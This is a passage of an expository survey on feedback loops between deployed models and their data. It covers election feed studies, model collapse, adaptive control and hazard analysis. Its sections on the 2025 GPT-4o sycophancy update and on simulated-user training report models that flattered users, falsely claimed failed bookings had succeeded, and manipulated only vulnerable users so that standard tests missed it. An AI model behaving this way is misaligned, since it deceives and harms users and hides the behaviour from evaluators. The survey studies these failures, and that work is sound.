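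### The case that feeds have little effect

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed algorithm can quickly polarise the average user. The experiments ran on the real platforms during a heated campaign. Nyhan and colleagues also found no significant difference in effects between liberals and conservatives, or between moderate and extreme users. Garcia's commentary on the studies, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (2023), says they show the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarisation. Joshua Tucker, another of the researchers, notes in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that social media is only one of many influences on people's views.

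The findings are also evidence against a strong feedback loop through political attitudes. If a large change in the feed barely moves attitudes in three months, a retrained model will be trained on nearly the same attitudes as the model before it. Convergence is easy under those conditions, much as it was for Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

But recommender systems usually learn from clicks, views and other engagement, not from surveys of political attitudes, so their feedback loop can be strong even if nobody's opinions change. The election studies therefore do not contradict the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which users' choices become more alike although their tastes are fixed.

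These experiments are more relevant to simulations in which recommendations change what people like, but the match is still imperfect. Jiang and colleagues model a person's interest in a particular item, which could grow without affecting that person's view of a political party. In their model, interest also changes only when the system shows the item. If a feed had already driven someone's interest to an extreme, hiding the item for three months would not change it. An experiment that reduces exposure could then find no effect even if earlier exposure had caused a large one.

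Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce exposure to like-minded content partly to minimise ethical concerns about increasing it. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about whether reducing such content is a remedy than about what years of exposure had already done.

### Three months and several years

The experiments were also too short to show whether small effects build up over years. Suppose a feed moves an attitude by 0.05 standard deviations every three months, a change the like-minded experiment could easily have missed. If none of the change wore off, it would add up to a full standard deviation in five years. If half of the accumulated change wore off every three months, the total would never exceed 0.1 standard deviations. At the end of the first three months, the measured change would be 0.05 standard deviations in both cases.

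Small effects from feeds could add up over years, but anyone who claims that feeds polarise people this way still has to show that the effects accumulate. People also meet opposing influences from family, work and other media, and a small push from a feed may soon fade. The election studies limit the plausible size of the effect over one election season, but they do not show whether it lasts.

Experiments on individual users also leave out changes in what other people post. If Facebook permanently ranked like-minded posts lower in everybody's feed, publishers and campaigners would probably change what they wrote. *Performative Power* allows for this by letting an investigator treat content creators as the participants. But an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers gives publishers almost no reason to adapt, so it cannot measure Facebook's influence on them.

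### Separating recommendations from choices

Researchers studying YouTube have tried to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of users' preferences. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tried to explain why studies using bots and studies using browsing records had conflicting results. The two methods measure different things. A bot that only follows recommendations shows where they lead if the user has no preferences, while a browsing record reflects both the recommendations and the user's choices.

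An audit can make bots more like real users by giving them a real person's viewing history. If one bot then watches what the person watched next and another follows only the recommendations, the difference between them shows how the person's choices departed from the recommendations. Because bots have no tastes, this comparison does not show how the recommendations might have changed the person's tastes.

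Browser extensions let researchers test how real users respond to changes in their feeds without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, describes how an extension reads the feed, changes selected posts and can add new controls to the page. The extension can move a post up or down, rewrite its text or alter the displayed number of likes. Researchers could, for example, lower only hostile political posts, which would avoid the problem with the newest-first feed, where many kinds of content changed together.

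### Measuring the whole loop

In the like-minded experiment, people in the treatment group engaged less with like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them, but they became more likely to engage with each one they saw. Suppose someone used to see 100 such posts and respond to 5, and now sees 65 and responds to 4. Their response rate has risen from 5% to about 6%. A model trained on response rates could then predict greater interest in like-minded posts and rank them higher again, which would partly undo the intervention.

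Selection could explain the higher rate even if people did not miss the content. Facebook lowered the posts in the ranking instead of removing them at random, so those that still appeared may have been the most appealing. To account for this, a model would need information about why those posts still appeared, in addition to the rates.

The experiment could not show which of these would happen. Its participants made up about 0.01% of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, so their behaviour would have had almost no influence on a model trained on all users' data. The same is true of the 85 people in the search experiment.

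To measure the full feedback loop, a platform would have to divide its users into separate groups, give each group its own model, and retrain each model only on its group's data. If the groups started with different rankings, several rounds of retraining would show whether the rankings became more or less alike. Social connections between the groups would make the comparison less reliable on a site such as Facebook, but this would matter less for a search engine because people mostly search alone.

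## Training experiments on language models

Researchers can retrain a small language model on its own output many times in a laboratory, whereas splitting a social network into groups with separate models would be difficult. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one token after another. Its output can influence later models in two ways. People publish text that models wrote, and developers collect it from the web for training. Users also react to a chatbot's answers, for instance with a thumbs-up, and developers can train the next version on those reactions.

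### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

With unlimited data, training a model only on its own text would not change it, because the model that best fits the text is the one that generated it. Every model would therefore be performatively stable. Real samples are finite, however, and sampling errors build up over repeated rounds of training.

A bell curve tends to lose variance when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Suppose an engineer draws 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable), draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the numbers as the true average is, so it underestimates the variance by 1% on average. The expected variance falls to 0.99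 after one round, 0.98 after two, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after 100.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. A typical curve still narrows, because the random errors multiply. For example, an estimate 10% too high followed by one 10% too low leaves the variance at 0.99. After 100 rounds, the typical variance is about 0.36, while a few very wide curves keep the average at 1. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this corrected estimate and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1. The curve's centre also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit.

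*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimation speeds up the collapse. Sample size also matters. If the sample doubled every round, starting from 100, even a curve fitted by maximum likelihood would lose only about 2% of its expected variance in total.

When each language model is trained on text from the previous one, rare subjects disappear first. If 1 sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease and the next model is trained on 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data could then never mention the disease, and neither could its successors. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety and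 barely resembles the original data.

### The collapse experiment of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia text. For each 64-token passage in the training set, the model produced the next 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next generation of the model.

Performance was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the original text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations received none of that text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of it, performance worsened only slightly. By the ninth generation without original text, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with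 tails of different colours.

The model in the experiment generated its text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. Two years earlier, Taori and Hashimoto (*Data Feedback Loops*, 2022) had found that this choice strongly affects whether a loop is stable.

### Why the most probable answer amplifies bias

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. People have labelled two thirds of the photographs "nurse". A model that always picks the more probable label picks "nurse" every time. If this model supplies 80% of the new labels and people supply the rest, 93% of the new labels will be "nurse". A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the original proportion.

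They prove a limit on the total bias in a data set that grows by m human examples and k model-made examples per round. If training never moves the bias by more than δ from its level in the training data, and this error does not grow as the data set does, then

total change in bias ≤ δ(m + k)/m

When the model supplies 80% of the new examples, (m + k)/m is 5. A training error of one percentage point can then lead to a change of at most five points, no matter how many rounds follow.

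Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop for 13 rounds with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose sentence completions made up 80% of the new data. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With beam search, the average per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding their estimated limit. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable tokens, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search, so amplification does not always make text more harmful.

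Some of the repetition in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues may therefore come from beam search. They tried to rule out repetition as the cause by penalising repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled. But a penalty pushes the model towards less suitable words, so this test doesn't show what random sampling would have done.

### Keeping the old data

Developers also have no obvious reason to throw away their old data each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two designs in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. In both, they trained a new model from scratch in each round, and each model generated a new data set as large as the original. The new data replaced the old data in one design and was added to all the existing data in the other.

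The original data were short children's stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. This table gives the loss on test stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

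By round 10, replacement had raised the GPT-2 loss to 2.91 and the perplexity from about 6 to 18. Keeping the old data lowered the loss slightly, possibly because training took more steps as the data set grew, so this doesn't show that the generated stories were as useful as the originals. The amount of data does not explain the whole difference between the designs. Replacing the old stories with a larger set each round, to match the size of the growing collection, still raised the GPT-2 loss to 2.18 by round 4.

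Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features. Let d be the number of features, T the number of examples added per round, and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Later errors are this number multiplied by

- n after n rounds, if new data replace the old
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if each replacement set is larger than the last by T examples
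- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the old data stay.

| Rounds | Replaced | Replaced by larger sets | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

When the old data are kept, the examples added in round i make up 1/i of the collection, so their noise moves the fitted weights by only 1/i as much. The sum of the squares of these factors, 1/i², never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

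The bound applies to regression, and experiments with other kinds of model gave less clear results. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept the old data, and details such as glasses became rarer.

### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Even in the regression, the error settles at 64% above its starting point while the data set keeps growing. If the added examples were real, the error would fall towards zero. A developer who buys more data to get a better model might reasonably call this a failure, even though the error stays bounded.

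Researchers have disagreed partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, and list three other phenomena that go by the same name. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter notion, "strong model collapse", in which even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. A model can collapse in this second sense but not the first, because an error that no longer falls is still bounded. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove for a statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable on purely synthetic data, and estimate how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before it collapses.

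*ForTIFAI* (2025) changes the training method by using a loss function that ignores tokens to which the model already gives a very high probability, since these are more likely to be machine-written. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began, but the paper does not claim that the method prevents collapse.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) distinguishes another design, in which developers add new real data every round. Hardt works out when this is enough to remove the influence of a language model's starting point. He treats human text as the stable signal and the model's own text as the feedback. If a share f of the training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the gap between the model and human text by 1 − f. With 10% human text, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size in 22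 rounds.

The gap still shrinks toward zero if the share of human text falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. For example, if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of its original size. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and about half of the original gap remains forever.

Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower, because the old generated text still contains the mistakes of early models and each new batch is a smaller share of the total. If every batch is 10% human text, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1). When the initial collection is as large as each later batch, reducing the gap to a tenth of its original size takes more than ten billion rounds.

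This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two analyses concern different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited samples, which excludes the sampling error that makes the bell curve collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start from real data, so sampling error is the only kind in their regression. Keeping old data limits new sampling errors but makes it harder to correct mistakes already in the collection. A developer therefore has more to gain from keeping the initial data set if it was good.

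*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) criticizes formal analyses for following a single chain of models, when thousands of models learn from and add to shared collections of text. It proposes an epidemic model in which contaminated data infect language models, and infected models contaminate more data. A developer that excludes its own models' text from training could then still inherit errors from another company's models.

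The training experiments described so far complete the loop from model to data to new model, often for several rounds, but leave people out. Nobody chooses which stories to publish, edits a bad paragraph, or changes how they write after reading the model's output.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a chatbot on users' ratings puts people back in the feedback loop. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

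OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

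The checks before release missed it:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The user trials were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users rate agreeable answers more highly than they deserve, excessive agreeableness will look like an improvement in such a trial. OpenAI does not spell out this reasoning.

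By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason to block the release.

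This case includes every step of the loop with real people. Users rated answers from earlier versions, the ratings became training data, and OpenAI released a new model. However, it covers only one turn of the loop, and the ratings were one of several changes. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the rating signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy it caused. Because OpenAI withdrew the update, no later model was trained mainly on reactions to the sycophantic one.

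### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, retrained a language model over many rounds on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model. In each round, the model talked to the users, who rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Most experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

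Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot reported it, so training produced a chatbot that claimed the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded answers that supported it, and the trained model encouraged them to give in.

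Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A model can exploit even a rare weakness because it can answer different people differently, without losing the majority's approval.

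The same selectivity hides the problem from standard tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking claims, but the chatbot began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

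These models didn't need to plan far ahead, because the reward came within one or two messages. The learners that Krueger and colleagues studied had to give up immediate reward to benefit from their influence later. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

The experiment runs the full feedback loop, but with simulated users. The researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward, so the results show how such ratings affect training but not how many real users would give them. The simulated users also follow the same instructions in every round. Real users might become more dependent on a flattering chatbot, which would strengthen the loop, or stop trusting it, which would weaken it. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models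 better at misleading real evaluators, though in lower-stakes tasks.

### Changes in how people speak

Chatbots may also change the human text that later models learn from. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both. But speakers may have used a chatbot to write their talks, so their own vocabulary may not have changed.

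Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. The latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT by combining other words with a similar history. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

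The rise in "delve" then reversed, and by the last six months of the data the word was 15% below the estimate in those podcasts. Speakers may have avoided it because the media had made it famous as a sign of machine writing, or they may have come across it less often because later GPT models used it less. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more frequent.

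An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused some of this change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. The test came minutes after the game, so it can't show whether the habit would last for months.

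Both studies of speech examine how language models change the way people speak, and therefore the data that later models could be trained on. They don't train a new model on the changed speech, so they don't show how it would affect one. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent safeguard against model collapse.

Hardt's calculation assumes that human text stays fixed as an anchor while the model changes. If human text instead moved 20% of the way towards the current model, and made up 10% of each round's training data, the gap between the model and the original human text would close by 8% per round instead of 10%. Shrinking the gap to a tenth would take 28 rounds instead of 22. Human text would still pull the model back, though more weakly, unless people copied the model completely. For a word such as "delve", which people came to use less than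 before, human text would for a time pull the model's usage below the original human level.

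## Control theory for controllers that learn

Control engineers were building systems that learn from their own operation decades before computer scientists proved theorems about retraining. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this field, known as adaptive control, to the 1950s. Engineers began with autopilots, because an aircraft handles differently at different speeds and altitudes and no single setting suits them all. A 1957 definition describes an adaptive controller as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A credit model that a bank keeps retraining fits that definition, with the borrowers as the system being controlled.

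### What a stability guarantee assumes

Consider a plant whose state is a single number, such as a room's distance from its target temperature. At each step

next state = a × state + c × input

where a describes how the state develops on its own and c how strongly the input affects it. The controller sets the input to −k × state, so each step multiplies the state by a − ck. The state shrinks towards zero if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. With a = 1.5 and c = 1, the state would grow by half at every step without control, and any k between 0.5 and 2.5 stabilises it.

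Engineers can design a controller without knowing the plant exactly. If they know that c is 1 and that a stays between 1.3 and 1.7, setting k to 1.5 keeps the multiplier between −0.2 and 0.2, even if a changes at every step. But this guarantee applies only to the k they analysed, and only if a stays within those limits while that controller is running. Retraining changes k, and performativity can change a in response.

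Suppose a is 1.5 when k is 1, and rises by 1.1 for each unit that engineers add to k. They measure a correctly and set k to 1.5, expecting the multiplier, a − k, to be 0. The change raises a to 2.05, so the multiplier is actually 0.55. They measure again and set k to 2.05, which gives 0.605. Each redesign would reduce the multiplier to 0 if a stayed fixed, but because a rises by 1.1 per unit of k, each one increases the multiplier by 10%. The eighth raises it to 1.07, which makes the system unstable. If a rose by 0.9 per unit of k, the multiplier would fall by 10% each time and the redesigns would converge. The critical value of this rate is 1, as it is for ρ in the convergence theorem.

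### Learning from data that the controller produced

Learning can fail even when the plant does not react to the choice of controller. Suppose a is 1.5, c is 1 and k is 1, but the engineers know only k. In their data, the state halves at every step, so they can infer that a − c = 0.5. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.7 and c = 0.2. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two pairs, because the input is always the negative of the state.

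If the engineers believe the wrong pair, they will set k to 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and expect the state to go straight to zero. The true multiplier is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, so a state of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. A smaller change would reveal the error safely. Raising k from 1 to 1.2 lowers the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3, which shows that c is 1.

Closed-loop identification is the problem of learning how a system behaves from data collected while a controller is acting on it. Outside disturbances make the problem worse because the controller reacts to them. On cold days a thermostat runs the heater more, and the room stays at about the same temperature. Someone who compared heating with room temperature, without data on the weather, could conclude that the heater does nothing. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, explains that a neural network trained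 on such data can learn the effects of the disturbances instead of the behaviour of the plant (the system being controlled). For a balancing robot, engineers often can't avoid the problem by switching the controller off, because the robot would fall over.

The lender has the same problem once its model is stable. Its forecast and the default rate are both 10%, which fits a baseline of 6% with feedback of 0.4. A baseline of 9% with feedback of 0.1 and a baseline of 2% with feedback of 0.8 fit equally well. If the lender stopped charging for risk, the default rate would be 6%, 9% or 2%, respectively. The early rounds of retraining could distinguish these cases because the forecast was still changing, but retraining at the stable point adds no information about the feedback.

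### Excitation and dual control

To learn about a plant, engineers need persistent excitation, which means that the signals vary independently enough over every period of some fixed length to separate the unknown parameters. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, designers usually achieve this through their choice of command signals. In the example above, they could also add small random changes to the input, since these would affect the next state only through c.

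Such probing makes control worse. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the state at every step, and the engineers add random probes of the same size to the input. After 100 steps they can estimate c with a standard error of about 0.1, but the probes have doubled the variance of the state. Probes half as large would raise the variance by only a quarter, but the engineers would need 400 steps to estimate c as precisely.

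In 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum used the term dual control for the problem of choosing inputs that probe the plant enough to learn about it but are cautious enough to keep it stable. Finding the ideal balance is usually too difficult, so engineers often rely on certainty equivalence, choosing the controller as if the current estimates were correct. The engineers who set k to 3.5 did this. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that adaptive control therefore modifies the principle by looking first for a stable controller and only later for an optimal one.

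Ordinary retraining also fits the next model as if deploying it would not change the data. Brown and colleagues note that it only "exploits" and never "explores". Miller and colleagues used a form of probing when they deployed random models to estimate a population's reaction.

### Slow adaptation beside a fast plant

Engineers can also adjust the controller slowly, so that the plant settles before the controller changes much. This separation of time scales lets them analyse the plant as if the controller were fixed, and the learning as if the plant had settled.

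Lippi states two conditions for this to work. For every fixed setting of the network, the plant must settle quickly into behaviour that depends only on that setting. The learning rate must also be below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss. On a parabola with curvature L, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηL. If η exceeds 2/L, each step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than it started.

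Lippi tested this on one simulated joint of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports a person's limbs. A conventional controller kept the joint stable while a network learned from 150 samples of small movements. The joint then had to make much larger movements, at which it became considerably stiffer. With the network's weights frozen, 64 of 100 runs diverged. These are the mean squared tracking errors in the other 36:

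| Controller | Error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network learning in limited steps | 0.0044 |
| With network learning very slowly | 0.710 |
| With network learning fast, steps unlimited | 19.3 |

Learning too slowly was thus worse than not learning at all. In a separate comparison, a classical adaptive controller had an error of 0.0062, so most of the improvement did not require a neural network.

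Lippi attributes the frozen network's failures to how it changes its own data. The experiment can't establish this, because the required movements also changed when the network took over. A network trained on small movements might fail on large ones even if it didn't influence which movements occurred.

Slow adaptation does not reduce ρ, which depends on how strongly the population reacts, although in both slow adaptation and systems with a small ρ, one update barely disturbs the data for the next. As with borrowers who respond slowly, small updates can stop forecasts from oscillating but only delay a runaway. If each point added to the forecast raises the outcome by 1.2 points, and a lender moves its forecast only a tenth of the way to the newly fitted value, the gap still grows by 2% a round, compared with 20% under full updates.

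Slow adaptation can also be unstable in physical plants. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this as a new phenomenon, one of several kinds of instability that small, neglected delays in a plant can cause.

### The failures of the 1980s

An early adaptive method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted a controller's parameters by gradient descent on its error. It could become unstable, especially if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had replaced it with methods that had stability proofs.

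These proofs assumed that engineers knew the structure of the plant and lacked only the values of its parameters. Real plants also have fast vibrations and delays that engineers leave out of their models, called unmodelled dynamics. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a simple plant with a fast, well-damped oscillation that the adaptive algorithm did not allow for. They varied the command signal and added disturbances to the measured output:

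| Command signal | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant plus wave at 16.1 radians per second | None | Unstable |
| Constant plus wave at 8 radians per second | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Wave at 16.1 | Unstable |
| Constant | Wave at 8 | Output seemed to settle, then became unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Output seemed to settle, then became unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant delays a wave by half a cycle, so the corrections reinforce the error instead of cancelling it. Engineers can avoid sending commands at that frequency, but they can't choose the frequencies of the disturbances.

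The last two cases have a different cause. The algorithm multiplies the error by a measured signal and keeps adding the result to a parameter. A disturbance appears in both the error and the signal, so the product contains the square of the disturbance, which is never negative. The parameter therefore keeps drifting in one direction until the controller reacts so strongly that the neglected oscillation dominates. Halving the part of the disturbance that remains in the output makes the drift take four times as long, but Rohrs and colleagues argue that the drift ends in instability however small the disturbance is. An engineer watching only the output would have seen a constant or regular error and no sign that the controller was changing.

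Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". Later research made that verdict too broad. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy. One is to use command signals with persistent excitation, and the other is to change the adjustment rule, which they compare to regularisation in machine learning. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved that projection, which keeps the parameters within set limits, also keeps all signals bounded for a class of plants that includes the one from 1983. Much like the limits on the parameters in Farina and Perdomo's results, this prevents runaway growth but doesn't guarantee good performance.

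Bursting is a related failure in which a system stays steady for a long time, suddenly swings widely and then recovers. A good controller can cause it by holding the state near zero. In the earlier example, the next state is then also near zero whatever a and c are, so the data hardly constrain the estimates of a and c, and small disturbances can move them. If the estimates drift to a = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the controller sets k to 3 and the true multiplier becomes −1.5. The state's swings then grow, which provides informative data. The estimates improve and the system settles, after which the drift can start again.

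*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes bursting among the problems that researchers had to explain and fix before engineers could trust adaptive control. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) showed that bursting can affect a wide class of estimation methods when excitation is insufficient. Because a burst can follow a long quiet period, such a period is weak evidence that a learning controller is safe.

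### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an experimental American X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive flight control system crashed, killing its pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a review for NASA, calls it the only aerospace flight accident in which the crew of a vehicle with such a system died.

According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an electrical fault in an onboard experiment started the accident, and the adaptive control system contributed to it. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulations to study the control system's anomalous behaviour. They also found that the accident resulted from interactions between systems and from oversights in the design of the pilot's interface. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* is more tentative, and examines how the interplay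 between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the instability.

The X-15's controller constantly adjusted its gains, which set how strongly it responded, to keep them near their critical values. This differs from fitting a model to past data, so the crash is poor evidence about closed-loop identification. It is better evidence that a controller that worked on earlier flights can behave unexpectedly when another part of the system fails.

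### Where people differ from plants

Several works treat retraining as a control problem. Hardt describes it as a closed loop between model and data. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, calls performative prediction a very strong form of control feedback, because the population's full response arrives at once. It warns that repeating a procedure designed for static systems can produce dynamics that are hard to manage. It also notes that the response depends on how an institution uses the predictions, which the model's parameters alone don't specify.

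Data without excitation resemble data from selective observation in that the current policy limits what engineers can learn, and collecting more data under the same policy doesn't help. But the control data lack only independent variation, so small probes can reveal c, whereas selective observation leaves out whole groups of cases. A bank that slightly lowers its approval cutoff learns about applicants just below the old cutoff but nothing about those far below it.

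The comparison with physical plants is weaker when people know the rule, although Lippi writes that the mechanism of degradation is identical in a robotic joint and a language model. A joint responds to the force the motor applies, whatever rule the controller used to choose it, while borrowers may respond to the rule itself, for instance by changing their payment patterns after learning what the model rewards. A bank that secretly varies a few interest rates at random can measure how borrowers respond to a rate, but not how they would respond to an announced policy for setting rates.

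People can also react to a model before its deployment. Suppose some borrowers stop repaying because they expect higher rates after the next retraining, and the default rate is 6 points plus 0.4 times the next forecast. If they foresee that forecast correctly, the default rate jumps from 6% to 10% at once, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The bank's forecasts then go from 6 to 10 and stay there. Estimating the feedback as the ratio of successive changes in the forecast would give 0/4, or zero, although the feedback is 0.4. Neither the distribution map nor the transition map of Brown and colleagues allows for this anticipation, because both make the data depend only on present and past models.

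## Hazard analyses that assume a fixed environment

A stability proof in control theory applies only to the plant (the system being controlled) that engineers assumed, and deploying a new controller can change that plant. Safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have the same weakness. They usually rely on a hazard analysis done before release, when engineers know only how people and institutions behaved without the system or with an earlier version of it.

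### How three methods represent the environment

A fault tree starts with a harmful event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a patient is harmed only if a hospital's automatic alert and a nurse both miss the signs of deterioration. The tree joins these two failures with an AND gate. If each misses 10% of deteriorating patients and the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same patient is 10% × 10%, or 1%. The tree represents the environment only as rates, such as how often patients deteriorate and how often nurses overlook it. Analysts take these rates as given, and the calculation does not change them once the alert is in use.

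Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that traditional hazard analysis works only if components operate independently and are not subject to feedback loops. They add that failure probabilities are meaningful only if failures are random, a condition that software and people don't satisfy. Leveson developed a rival method, so this is a critic's account. The handbook also mentions a fault tree that Leveson calls the most complete she had seen in 35 years. Its makers cared more about completeness than about calculating probabilities. A fault tree can therefore include changes in human behaviour, but they are hard to quantify.

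Engineers often use an operating-domain argument for automated vehicles. They specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather, and argue that the risk within those conditions is acceptable. To do this, they need to know how well the vehicle handles each situation and how often it encounters that situation (the exposure).

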